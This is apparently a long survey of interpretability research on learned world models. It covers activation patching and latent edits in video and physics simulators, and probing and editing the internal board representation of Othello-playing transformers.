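A one-image test shows how the rest of a network responds to a forced feature. A test on a simulator also shows how the edit affects later states. Suppose a researcher changes the internal record of a ball's velocity. If the simulator has learned how balls move, the ball should reach the wall at a different time and bounce off at a different place. The researcher forces only the first change, so each later consequence further tests the simulator's *dynamics*, the computation that turns one state into the next.

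An edit that persists is weaker evidence of learned world rules than one that has the correct consequences. An altered patch of ground may stay altered just because the simulator copies most of the previous frame. An edit can also fade in a simulator with good dynamics if it changed one part of the internal state while other parts still described the old situation.

*RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a correction remains after the editing stops. It tests each of three simulators on three tasks. DIAMOND generates frames by diffusion, DreamerV3 updates a recurrent memory at every step, and STORM uses a transformer to process earlier states. The tasks are Crafter, a survival game on a grid of tiles; Cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole; and CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels.

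Every trial followed the same plan. The simulator received real frames and made four predictions on its own. The researchers then edited its activations while it produced one more prediction, and let it make another eight without help. A parallel run used the same actions and random numbers but no edit. For each prediction *h* steps after the edit,

gain(h) = accuracy of the edited run − accuracy of the unedited run

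where accuracy means agreement with the real frames. It concerns the tiles in Crafter, the position of the cart and pole in Cartpole, and the terrain in CoinRun. The test set had 229 editing events, and the researchers ran each one with three random seeds in every simulator.

Yao and colleagues' main intervention, a form of activation patching, replaced an activation with the one the simulator computes from real observations. In one CoinRun trial with STORM, this raised terrain accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, still better than the unedited run's 61.3%. They chose this trial because it shows a clear repair followed by a decline. Its gains are much larger than STORM's average gains on CoinRun.

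The table gives average gains in percentage points. The last column shows the best of ten "fitted editors", methods that compute the correction without the reference activation.

| Simulator | Task | Copied activation, at the edit | Copied activation, next eight steps | Best fitted editor, next eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND | Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 0.32 |
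| DIAMOND | CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 2.25 |
| DreamerV3 | Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3 | Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 3.22 |
| DreamerV3 | CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| STORM | Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 2.06 |
| STORM | Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| STORM | CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 0.44 |

Copied activations improved the later predictions in all nine combinations. In five of them, the average gain shrank as the researchers included more future steps. In DIAMOND on Cartpole, it grew, reaching 12.71 points at the eighth step. The edited predictions may still have been getting worse there, since the gain also grows when the unedited predictions get worse faster.

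### Why fitted editors often failed

The ten fitted editors included probe directions, average differences between activations, and small trained networks. Each used a description of the real frame to predict a suitable change to the activations. Of 90 combinations of editor, simulator and task, 68 did worse on the test data than on the data used to choose their settings, and 25 helped on the earlier data but did harm on the test data. Each task had only 15 to 36 training events, so these failures are weak evidence of what an editor with plenty of data could do.

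Yao and colleagues also separated the effect of an edit's size from that of its direction. For DIAMOND on Crafter, they shrank the copied correction to the size of the edit made by LoReFT, a trained editor that changes activations only along a few directions. The gain over eight steps fell from 10.76 to 0.48 points, close to LoReFT's own 0.18, so LoReFT's edits were mostly too small. For STORM on Cartpole, the copied correction at LoReFT's size gained 10.02 points while LoReFT gained 0.59, so LoReFT's edits were large enough but in the wrong direction.

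A fitted editor beat the copied activation in only one case, Cartpole with DreamerV3, where LoReFT gained 3.22 points and the copied activation gained 0.92. But LoReFT gained the same 3.22 points when the requested change was zero. It seems to have learned a general adjustment that improves this simulator's Cartpole predictions, whatever state the researcher requests. Better predictions are therefore not enough to show that an edit produced the intended state.

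Correcting the current prediction and improving later ones are evidently different objectives. A version of LoReFT trained on the errors of the next four predictions, instead of the error at the edit, did better than the original in three of nine combinations at the edit and in six of nine by steps 17 to 24. With DIAMOND on Cartpole, it gained 3.24 points over eight steps, compared with 0.32 for the original. With DIAMOND on CoinRun, it made predictions worse both at the edit and over the next eight steps.

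### Starting a different collision

The corrections in RolloutFaith push a simulator towards what happened. A more direct test of a rule is to change the state to one that did not happen and compare the rollout with what should follow. Liu and Chen did this in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026), using two discs that move and collide in a closed arena. Their simulator receives noisy measurements of the discs and keeps an internal state of 192 numbers. An ordinary physics program computes what should happen after the change.

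The main edit changes one disc's horizontal or vertical velocity at a chosen moment. To find a compact way of making that change, Liu and Chen recorded the simulator's internal state in 1,024 pairs of cases, with and without the altered velocity, and subtracted one from the other. A singular value decomposition then gave the directions that account for most of these differences. The edited state is

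z* = z + U_r c

where the columns of U_r are the first *r* directions and *c* says how far to move along each. The number of directions, *r*, is the *rank* of the edit. A linear formula computes *c* from the discs' positions and velocities and the requested change, so nobody needs to know the correct altered state in advance. After a single edit, the simulator ran for 12 steps without further observations or corrections.

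Liu and Chen first confirmed that the simulator could predict the altered future when it received the altered measurements as ordinary input. Without this check, a failed edit would have been ambiguous, because the simulator might have been unable to continue from the new velocity at all.

Edits of rank 1 and 2 failed, and rank 4 was the smallest that passed. The researchers then fixed the procedure and applied it to three newly trained simulators. They scored cases without a collision separately from cases where the original path contained a collision and the edit substantially changed what followed. Two simulators passed both tests. The third succeeded in 97.3% of the collision cases but only 71.1% of the others, too few to pass. Random edits of the same size did not produce the intended path in any of the three, and neither did edits for the wrong disc or the wrong moment.

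The formula was fitted only to changes in one velocity component, but it could also change both components of a disc's velocity at once. In simulators whose training included only one-component changes, changing both worked in a median of 90.1% of held-out cases. A separate memorised response for each kind of edit would not easily explain this. However, the simulators had seen many paths with altered velocities during training, so the results concern a familiar kind of change in a very simple world.

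Edits to position gave no such evidence. Liu and Chen shifted one coordinate of a disc by a small amount, and the rollouts met the accuracy criteria in all three simulators they tried. But rollouts with random edits or no edit also met them. The unedited path was evidently close enough to the altered one to pass, so passing did not show that the edit had worked. Edits to the wrong disc were not clearly worse either. The internal state may still contain usable information about position, but this experiment could not detect its use.

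### Where an edit goes after the first step

Changing the internal state along four directions is enough to start the altered collision, but those directions don't contain the computation that continues it. Liu and Chen estimated how such a change affects the next internal state. Only about 2 or 3% of the effect stayed within the four directions, and the rest spread through the other 188 dimensions. Liu and Chen therefore describe the four directions as an entry point for interventions, not a small self-contained model of the discs.

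Yao and colleagues tested more directly which part of the simulator's state carried the gain. One step after an edit, they reset only one part to its value in the unedited run, then measured how much of the gain remained in steps 9 to 24. If the gain disappeared, that part had been carrying it.

DIAMOND's only memory is its last four frames. In Crafter, a copied activation gave a later gain of 5.43 points. Resetting the newest frame cut this gain to 0.01, while resetting the other three left it at 5.40. In DreamerV3, the edit changed the numbers from which the simulator samples its description of the current moment, but the effect lasted in the recurrent memory, which the original edit hadn't touched. On Cartpole, later resetting the description reduced LoReFT's gain only from 4.75 to 4.74 points, while resetting the recurrent memory reduced it to 0.20. In STORM, resetting either the current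 description or the stored history roughly halved the gain from a copied activation on Cartpole.

An edit can thus change the next frame without having a lasting effect, if it never reaches the part of the state that the simulator carries forward. A failed rollout is poor evidence against a learned rule unless the experimenter knows that the edit reached that part. Even then, resetting one part of the state mixes edited and unedited values that may not be compatible, so how much of the edit's effect is lost is not a pure measure of what that part stores.

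### Knowing the state without knowing what an action does

An experimenter can also test a simulator's dynamics without editing its internal features. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, intervened by changing actions in the environment and giving the simulator the same actions as ordinary input. This is closer to a test that uses only inputs and outputs, although a probe still has to read the predicted result from the simulator's internal state.

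The main experiment used Cheetah, a physics program with a running figure, and three trained versions of LeWorldModel, a simulator that learns from video without information about the task. Vakalis ran different motor commands for five steps from the same starting point and measured the real effect of the action as the difference in the figure's final speeds. LeWorldModel then predicted the outcome of the same commands, and the probe read the speeds from its predicted states.

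Vakalis interpreted the simulators' predictions only after checking the probe in two ways. The probe had to read the current speed from the simulator's encodings of real observations, and it had to detect the action's real effect when given the real outcome. It passed both checks, with R² scores of 0.58 to 0.61 for the current speed and 0.13 to 0.20 for the real effects. A perfect score is 1, and for effects a score below zero is worse than guessing that the action makes no difference. The simulators' predicted effects scored between −6.33 and −3.36.

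The simulators did respond to the actions, and their predicted internal changes pointed in broadly the same direction as the real ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. A general comparison of internal states would therefore have looked reassuring. But the component from which the probe decodes speed was almost unrelated to the real effect on speed and about twice as large as it should have been.

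The probe detected even the real effects only faintly, which weakens the measurement. It was also trained on states that the simulator encoded from real observations. Predicted states may represent speed somewhat differently, and if so, part of the error comes from the probe. Vakalis notes that a nonlinear probe might find information that this one missed.

The extreme result did not occur in every test. Five versions of another simulator, PreJEPA, predicted almost no effect on Cheetah, with scores from −0.005 to 0.064. When Vakalis tested three versions of LeWorldModel on Finger Spin, a task in which a simulated finger turns a hinged object, they scored −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37. In all 11 cases, the probe estimated the true value more accurately from the real outcome than from the predicted one.

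LeWorldModel had done comparatively well on a coarser test of the same running task, in which Vakalis compared whole outcomes instead of the differences between actions. Its error was less than half that of TD-MPC2, a simulator trained on the task's rewards. Over five steps, much of the outcome probably depends on how the figure is already moving, so a simulator can predict the outcome fairly well while getting the action's contribution wrong.

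## Editing the board held inside an Othello model

The rules of a board game are exact, so a short program can list every legal move for any arrangement of pieces, even one that could never occur in a game. An experimenter who alters a model's record of the board therefore knows which moves should become legal or illegal. By contrast, an experimenter who changes the velocity of a simulated disc needs a physics program to compute the right outcome, and must allow for some error in the comparison.

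### The game and the model

Othello is a game for two players on a board of eight by eight tiles, with columns A to H and rows 1 to 8. The game starts with two black and two white discs in the centre, and black moves first. On each move, a player puts a disc on an empty tile and must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. All trapped discs change colour. A player with no legal move misses the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins. Every move adds a disc and no disc leaves the board, so a game has at most 60 moves.

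In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict the next move from only the list of earlier moves. The model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers, a residual stream of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each tile except the four in the centre. The vectors for these tokens started out random, so the model was never given the fact that D3 lies next to D4, or that there is a board at all.

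The main version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, so strategy is no help in predicting the next move. On games held out from training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained model. Another version, trained on human championship games, predicted an illegal move 5.17% of the time.

Checking only whether the top prediction is legal is a lenient test, because it ignores the probability the model gives to other moves. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves. Averaged over 1,000 games, the total stayed low but grew during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

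Othello has far too many possible games for the model to have stored them all. As a check, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the model without any game that began with it, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The error rate was still only 0.02%. Memorised games therefore can't explain the performance, but the model might still rely on patterns in the move lists that have nothing to do with a board.

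### Reading the board from the activations

To look for a board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of tiles in every layer. Nonlinear probes, which had a hidden layer, did much better, misclassifying only 1.7% after layer 7. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% when trained on an Othello-GPT with random weights, so the nonlinear probes were evidently not computing the board themselves from traces of the moves in the activations.

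### Changing one disc

Li and colleagues edited the board by gradient descent on the activations, as Chen and colleagues later did to move objects in Stable Diffusion. Suppose the probe reads tile D4 as white and the experimenters want it to read black. They compute the error *L* between the probe's output and the altered board, work out how *L* would change with each of the 512 numbers *x* in the residual stream, and take a small step that reduces it:

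x_new = x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here α sets the size of the step. The researchers repeat the step until the probe classifies D4 as black. They edit only the residual stream at the latest move, from which the model predicts the next one. They then run the next layer, edit its output the same way, and continue through the last layer. Starting at layer 4 worked best, which means editing five layers in a row.

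The method might also disturb tiles it is meant to leave unchanged, because the same 512 numbers encode the whole board. Li and colleagues tried penalizing changes to the other 63 tiles, but this did not clearly help. Of the nine penalty strengths they tried, one improved the results slightly and the other eight worsened them.

The opening position shows what an edit should do. White has discs on D4 and E5, black has discs on D5 and E4, and it is black's turn. The table compares black's possible moves on the real board with those on a board where D4 is black.

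| Black's move | D4 is white (real board) | D4 is black (altered board) |
|---|---|---|
| D3 | Legal: traps D4 against D5 | Illegal: traps nothing |
| C4 | Legal: traps D4 against E4 | Illegal: traps nothing |
| F5 | Legal: traps E5 against D5 | Legal, for the same reason |
| E6 | Legal: traps E5 against E4 | Legal, for the same reason |
| F6 | Illegal: no black disc beyond E5 and D4 | Legal: traps E5 against D4 |

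After the edit, the model should drop D3 and C4, keep F5 and E6, and add F6. The addition is the most informative part. An intervention that merely damaged the model might lower the probability of some moves, but it would be unlikely to raise the one move that the altered board makes legal. (The actual experiments edit later positions, because Othello-GPT needs at least one move as input.)

Li and colleagues score an edit by counting the legal moves on the altered board and taking that number of the model's top predictions. The error count is the number of illegal moves among these predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them. The altered board in the example has three legal moves, so they would take the top three predictions. A model unaffected by the edit would still rank D3, C4, F5 and E6 highest, so its top three would leave out F6 and include D3, C4 or both. That makes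 two errors if it includes one of them, or four if it includes both.

### Boards that no game can reach

No sequence of legal moves leads to the altered board in the example. Every move adds a disc, so the only reachable board with four discs is the opening position, which has two of each colour.

Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that produced a reachable board and 1,000 that produced an unreachable one. The model averaged 0.12 errors on the reachable boards, compared with 2.68 without the edit, and 0.06 on the unreachable boards, compared with 2.59. Errors come in pairs, because each illegal move among the predictions takes the place of a legal one. The model's predictions were therefore entirely correct on at least 94% of the reachable boards and 97% of the unreachable ones. The small difference between the two sets probably means little, since they contain different positions.

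When an edit produces a board that legal play can reach, the model may be relying on memory. The edited activations might resemble those from a training game that reached the same board, and the model could then continue as such games usually do. No training game contains an unreachable board, so there the model has to derive the legal moves from the discs or from a proxy for them.

Unreachable boards are still familiar in some respects. Each one differs from the board of a legal game by a single disc, although Li and colleagues describe these boards as far from anything in the training data. Whether a move is legal depends on the lines that run out from its tile, and most lines on an unreachable board are ordinary. In the example, F6 becomes legal because of a white disc with a black disc behind it, an arrangement that must occur in a huge number of training games. The test therefore rules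 out memory for whole games and whole boards. But the model could still have learned a large collection of separate responses to common lines, which would give the same answers as the rule wherever they covered all the relevant lines.

In a related experiment, Li and colleagues took a model's top prediction, changed the model's internal record of each tile in turn, and measured how far the probability of that move fell. In the model that learned from random games, it fell most for the tiles that made the move legal. When a move trapped several discs, only the one nearest the move affected the prediction, which is what the rule requires. Suppose a black move would trap two white discs in a row. If the nearer one were black, the move would trap nothing on that line, but if the farther one were black, the move would still trap the nearer one and remain legal.

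These results are maps of individual boards, with no overall score. In the championship model, many additional tiles affected the prediction, which is unsurprising because expert players consider the whole board when choosing among legal moves. This model also performs poorly when other legal moves replace some of the moves in a game.

### Why one edit was not enough

In one example, Li and colleagues edited layer 5 to change the colour of tile C4 on the board. The probe read the new colour after the edit, but it read the old colour again after the next layer ran. They repeated the edit at that layer and in later ones, and eventually the model stopped restoring the old colour.

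An edit to a disc's colour can fail because it contradicts the list of moves, much as the effect of a forced door signal in the church generator depended on whether wall or sky surrounded it. The experimenters change the residual stream only at the latest move, so the streams at all earlier moves still carry information about the original game. The next layer's attention module brings that information in, which can restore the old colour. Li and colleagues give this explanation for the weakness of single-layer edits in their 2025 paper on what counts as a world model. They think a single edit might have a strong effect if someone found a way to change all positions in a layer together.

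Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, also had to edit several layers before the predictions changed. They suggest that the edit may not remove all the information earlier layers left in the edited stream, so later layers can still use what remains. Alternatively, later layers may compensate for the edit, as sometimes happens in language models (the "Hydra effect"). Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, repeated this kind of edit in newly trained models and applied it to all eight layers at once. They note that this may be more intervention than necessary, and they leave single-layer edits and compensation as open questions.

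One could test the first explanation by making a single edit and then blocking attention to the earlier moves. If the old colour still came back, the earlier positions could not be its source.

The failure of a single edit is poor evidence that a model doesn't use its record of the board. Single-layer edits still had some effect, though a weaker one. Repeating the edit up to the last layer could instead overstate how much the model uses that record, because an edit so close to the output might change the predicted moves directly, without any rule acting on the altered board.

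When Li and colleagues edited only the deepest layers, the probe decoded the altered board, but the model's predicted moves still fitted the original one. They attribute this to too little computation being left for the model to adapt. The edit apparently works only if several layers can still process it, which would make sense if those layers compute the legal moves from the board. Starting the edits too early also gave worse results, because the first layers do not yet contain a reliable board to edit.

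Repeating the edit also limits what the experiment can show. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model's work as two steps, updating the board and then using it to predict legal moves. Researchers have since traced parts of both steps to individual neurons. The experimenters force the disc back each time it changes, which overrides the update and tests only how the model uses the resulting board. Their edits are strong evidence that the model derives legal moves from its record of the board, but they show little about how it works out which discs a move turns over.

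### Discs as "mine" and "yours"

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda reported that the model stores the board along directions that distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, rather than black discs from white ones. Li and colleagues had concluded that the model stores the board in a nonlinear form, because linear probes could not read it.

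This explains why the earlier linear probes failed. Suppose one direction in the residual stream separates "mine" from "yours". A black disc that stays black is "mine" when black is the current player and "yours" on the next move, so its activations switch sides with each move. A linear probe for "black" would have to classify both sides the same way, which it can't do. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by combining "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is.

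Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and the best layer gave an accuracy of 99.6%. For black, white and empty, the best linear probes reached 75.0% and the best nonlinear ones 98.7%. The first researchers probed for colours because people see black and white discs on an Othello board. When the discs are described by owner, the rule is the same for both players, so the model can use the same computations on every turn.

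The new description also made the edit much simpler. To turn an opponent's disc on D4 into one of the current player's, the experimenter adds the probe's direction for "D4 is mine", at a chosen strength, to the residual stream at each layer. On 1,000 test boards, this produced an average of 0.10 errors per board, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 without an edit. The result is hardly better than the gradient method's, but it is easier to interpret because a fixed direction leaves the experimenter much less freedom. Gradient descent can make any change to the 512 numbers that alters the output of a nonlinear probe, including changes that the rest of the network doesn't use.

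Nanda and colleagues also erased discs by adding the direction for "empty". The model then made an average of only 0.02 errors per board, compared with 2.73 without an edit. Discs never leave the board in Othello, so no training game contains the same move twice. But if the erased tile is a legal move on the altered board, the model must predict a move that already appears in its input. A model that had only learned never to repeat a move would fail in these cases. The average includes other cases too, but it is so low that the model can't have failed on many of these.

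They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting it for one such disc, to simulate the disc keeping its colour, reduced the average number of errors from 1.686 to 0.486. The direction therefore affects the model's predictions, but editing it changes the board less completely.

The edits also work late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues edited 1,000 boards from the second half of the game, from about move 30 onward, the model made 0.112 errors per board, compared with 1.988 without an edit. In this half, the model sometimes gets all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it gets the whole board right, and this becomes more common as the board fills up. It may then be using a shortcut that doesn't need every disc. The edits show that the record of the board still influences the final prediction, even if the model has another way of reaching it.

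In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) likewise found that a linear representation of the opponent's pieces causally affects the model's predictions, and that the strength of the effect depends on the layer and the size of the model.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, fitted a probe that has one vector for each square, one for each colour, and a matrix that combines them. They could recover the linear probes directly from its parameters. So the directions for "D4 is mine" and "D5 is mine" probably share parts, and the directions used for editing may be projections of a more structured representation.

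### What a board probe has to beat

A probe can score well on Othello boards without any information about flips. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, built a baseline that knows which player placed each disc but never computes a flip, and it correctly classified 80% of tiles as black, white or empty. A linear probe of the model's activations scored 74% on the same task, so its score was not evidence that the model tracks flips.

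The "mine" and "yours" probes passed this check easily. Garg's baseline scored 81% for that version of the task, and a linear probe scored 99%. Garg expresses such results as a share of the available room for improvement:

(probe score − baseline score) / (highest possible score − baseline score)

The highest possible score is 100%, because the moves completely determine the board. The linear probe recovered 92% of what the baseline missed. A nonlinear probe for black and white recovered only 45%, but this figure depends on how well the probe was trained. Li and colleagues reported 98.3% accuracy for their own nonlinear probe, which would correspond to roughly 90% on this measure if the two sets of test boards are comparable.

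### Other models and other probes

The original results came from one small architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to predict two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%, compared with the less than 0.2% expected if the errors were independent.

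Yuan and Søgaard tested whether a linear map could align one model's activations with another's. For the random games, the average similarity after alignment ranged from 73% to 97%, depending on the pair of models and the method. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence that the models learned the board than the earlier probes provided.

That seems too generous. They did not edit the activations, so similarity between models can't show that any of them uses a board to choose moves. The activations also came from the final layer, where two models that predict similar moves from the same game should look alike whatever their earlier layers computed. The models compared here had trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, models with that much training still chose an illegal move between 24% and 38% of the time, so high similarity is evidently compatible with a poor grasp of the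 rule. The experiment does suggest that different architectures arrive at related internal descriptions of a game, which makes it less likely that the board in Othello-GPT is peculiar to one network.

How well an edit works also depends on the kind of probe. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) found this in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, using a transformer trained on chess moves. They erased the piece that the model was about to move and measured how much probability went to moves that would be legal without it. This was 41.0% with no edit, since the model's most likely move had become impossible, and 88.8% with an edit based on a linear probe.

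Davis and colleagues also built edits from sparse autoencoders, networks that represent activations using a few features from a large set. These edits barely improved on making no edit, though many researchers had hoped that such features would allow cleaner edits. Davis and colleagues suspect that the autoencoders learn features that make the activations easy to reconstruct, which need not correspond to pieces and squares.

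The effect of the linear edits depended on the vector's direction. A random vector of the same length left the model's most probable move unchanged in 98.75% of cases, while the probe's vector left it unchanged in only 0.05%. But the edited model gave about 11% of its probability to moves that were illegal on the altered board, compared with about 0.3% for illegal moves on the real board before editing. The error counts for Othello can miss such an increase because they depend only on which moves rank highest. Li and colleagues also checked a measure based on the full probability distribution, and it followed the same trend as their error counts.

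## How Othello models compute and switch between rules

When an experimenter changes one disc in Othello-GPT's record of the board, the predicted moves change to fit. Some later part of the network must therefore work out the legal moves from that record. The transformer has to check all the tiles more or less at the same time, because the record of the whole board is one vector of 512 numbers and each layer processes it only once. It can't loop through the empty tiles and look along the eight directions in turn, as a programmer would write it.

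Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, define a "board pattern" as any line of discs that makes a particular move legal. They count 1,036 patterns, 15 to 18 for each tile. The board is small enough that a network could feasibly have an accurate detector for every pattern, which would let it identify every legal move from a correct representation of the board.

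### Neurons that detect patterns

Lin and colleagues looked for these detectors among the neurons of Othello-GPT's multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). They counted a neuron as "on" when its activation exceeded a threshold, then compared when it was on with which patterns were present across 60,000 board positions. They measured the match with an F1 score, which is 1 when a detector identifies every case with no false positives. They found 610 neurons that matched a group of patterns with a score above 0.99.

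The researchers then kept only neurons whose patterns all make the same move legal. In layers 4 to 6 (of layers numbered 0 to 7), these neurons covered 75.2% of all patterns at the same standard. When the researchers accepted scores above 0.9, the share rose to 90.6%.

Switching off one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and hardly affected other moves. The effect is small, perhaps because other neurons detect the same pattern or because the move is also legal along another line. In layer 7, however, switching off a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by 15% on average. Each move in the training games is a random choice among the legal moves, so the best prediction gives all legal moves the same probability. Lin and colleagues suspect that this is why neurons in the last layer lower the probability of their moves.

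They also studied how the model works out who owns each disc. People update the board after every move, but an eight-layer network can't carry out up to 60 updates in sequence. One circuit in the first two layers uses a shortcut. If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, it shifts the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is a good guess, but it is wrong if B4 or C4 still belongs to the current player, and later layers then have to correct it.

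Other neurons respond mainly to the move number. Lin and colleagues think these "clock neurons" raise or lower the probability of certain tiles at different stages of the game. Corners, for example, are impossible in the first few moves and common late in the game. The researchers' best guess is that the whole model is a bag of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also contains a single short algorithm.

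### Fitting decision trees to neurons

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues automated the search for rule-based neurons. For each neuron, they built a decision tree that predicts how active the neuron will be from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions, such as "is C1 empty?". The questions could be about the state of any tile, the latest move, or the discs that move flipped. In layer 5, the trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons well, with an R² above 0.7.

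When the researchers replaced well-described neurons in whole layers with their trees' predictions, the model still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the neurons instead sharply reduced accuracy, especially in layers 5 and 6. So the trees preserve most of what these neurons contribute.

A finer experiment tested whether a neuron detects the specific pattern its tree describes. For each of the 60 playable tiles, Singh and colleagues picked two three-tile patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one straight. They zeroed the neurons whose trees matched one pattern, then compared the model's predictions of the move in positions with only that pattern and positions with only the other. If the neurons detect that pattern, the predictions should get worse mainly in the positions that contain it.

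| Effect on the legal move | All 60 tiles: matching pattern | All 60 tiles: other pattern | 48 outer tiles: matching pattern | 48 outer tiles: other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability, in percentage points | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Cases below 10% of original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Cases below 5% of original probability | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
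| Cases below 1% of original probability | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

Singh and colleagues summarise the damage as roughly five to ten times greater for the matching pattern, but that range fits only the two strictest thresholds on the outer tiles. The average probability fell about twice as much for the matching pattern. Even on the outer tiles, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of cases, which the researchers take as a sign that they had missed some mechanisms.

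Other neurons probably read the same board and detect the same pattern in a way that short trees describe badly. A second copy of the board is an unlikely explanation, because erasing the directions that encode a tile at the end of layer 5 reduced a newly trained linear probe's accuracy from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance level for three options.

The trees similarly fail to capture flips. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) examines rules that specify how many discs have to flip in one direction before the line reaches a given tile. Singh and colleagues cite this work for "global" flip circuits, which carry changes of ownership across moves and don't reduce to short rules for single neurons.

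### Whether a collection of detectors is a rule

Lin and colleagues contrast heuristics with an algorithm that has a short description. I think this contrast is less sharp than it looks for the legality step, because the architecture forces separate checks.

A reader of their report commented that a compiled program with nested loops also looks like a long series of local checks when it runs on a processor. If the checks ran in parallel, they would lose even their order and look like unrelated computations. The reader suggested asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of checks.

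Legality has such a description, since the rule of Othello generates all 1,036 patterns. The clock neurons and the shortcut for A4 instead rely on what tends to happen in random games, so "heuristic" is a fair name for them.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) credits Othello-GPT with real understanding of the game, largely because the board edits work. But it also argues that neural networks tend to learn patchworks, in which evidence that one part is right is only weak evidence that the others are. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success can't show whether a model relies on a few unifying mechanisms or many shallow ones.

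The two possibilities predict different errors. If one shared procedure handled every line, success on rows would be good evidence of success on diagonals. With separate detectors, each pattern needs its own test, and errors should be more common where training examples were scarce. Garg found that Othello-GPT's top move was legal in 99.94% of positions overall but in 98.67% of positions after a pass, an error rate more than twenty times as high. This fits separate detectors. However, these positions are also harder because the move list doesn't mark passes, so the model has to work out that a player had no legal move.

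Li and colleagues removed a quarter of the game tree from training, but that experiment doesn't settle the question either. The remaining games almost certainly contain the same local patterns, so a model could still have learned separate detectors from them.

A better test would withhold a pattern. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) did this with a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones. Gray hid the correct answer for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns throughout training. Changing any single cell reverses the answer, so copying the answer from the most similar patterns would give the wrong result. The only clue was indirect, because a wrong value for the hidden pattern causes errors at later steps, where training did score the model.

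Small transformers recovered the hidden answer in 8 of 80 runs with short training. With longer training on neighbourhoods that had failed at first, they recovered it in 47 of 60 runs. For a rule with wider neighbourhoods, all ten runs succeeded when the training signal passed through several steps of prediction, and none did when the model predicted one step at a time. Transformers can therefore learn a rule that covers a case they were never shown, but success depends heavily on the training.

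The Othello version would withhold the training signal at positions where a move is legal only because of one chosen pattern, then test the model on those positions. Deleting the games that use the move would not work, because the model would learn from the remaining games that the move is never played there. If the model correctly predicted that the withheld moves are legal, that would be strong evidence that the detectors share some structure.

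### One model for two games

Another way to separate a rule from the board is to train one model on games that share a board but differ in their rules. Chawla and colleagues built several for MetaOthello:

| Game | When a move is legal | What happens to trapped discs |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | It traps at least one opposing disc | All change colour |
| NoMidFlip | As in Classic | Only the outermost two in a line change colour |
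| DelFlank | It is next to one of the player's own discs | They leave the board |
| Iago | As in Classic | As in Classic, but each tile has a different token |

Each transformer has eight layers and was trained on either 20 million random games of one kind or 40 million split equally between two kinds. Its input is the list of moves, with no label for which kind of game it is.

Classic and NoMidFlip stay compatible for a long time. If a move traps one or two discs in a line, both games flip all of them. If it traps three, NoMidFlip leaves the middle one alone, and from then on the same moves describe two different boards. Chawla and colleagues call a move list *ambiguous* if it is legal in both games but leads to different boards and different legal moves. The best prediction is then a mixture:

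P(move) = P(Classic | moves so far) × P(move | Classic) + P(NoMidFlip | moves so far) × P(move | NoMidFlip)

A random player chooses among all legal moves with equal probability, so a given game is more likely when there were fewer legal moves to choose from along the way.

The models predicted moves well. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the best prediction and 0 is no better than giving every move the same probability, the mixed model scored 0.991 on Classic and 0.983 on NoMidFlip. Models trained on only one of the games scored 0.995 and 0.988.

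The mixed models largely use the same board representation for both games. When Chawla and colleagues edited a disc in one game using directions from a probe trained on the other, the edit worked nearly as well as with that game's own probe. This held even for Classic and DelFlank, whose probe directions are only moderately similar.

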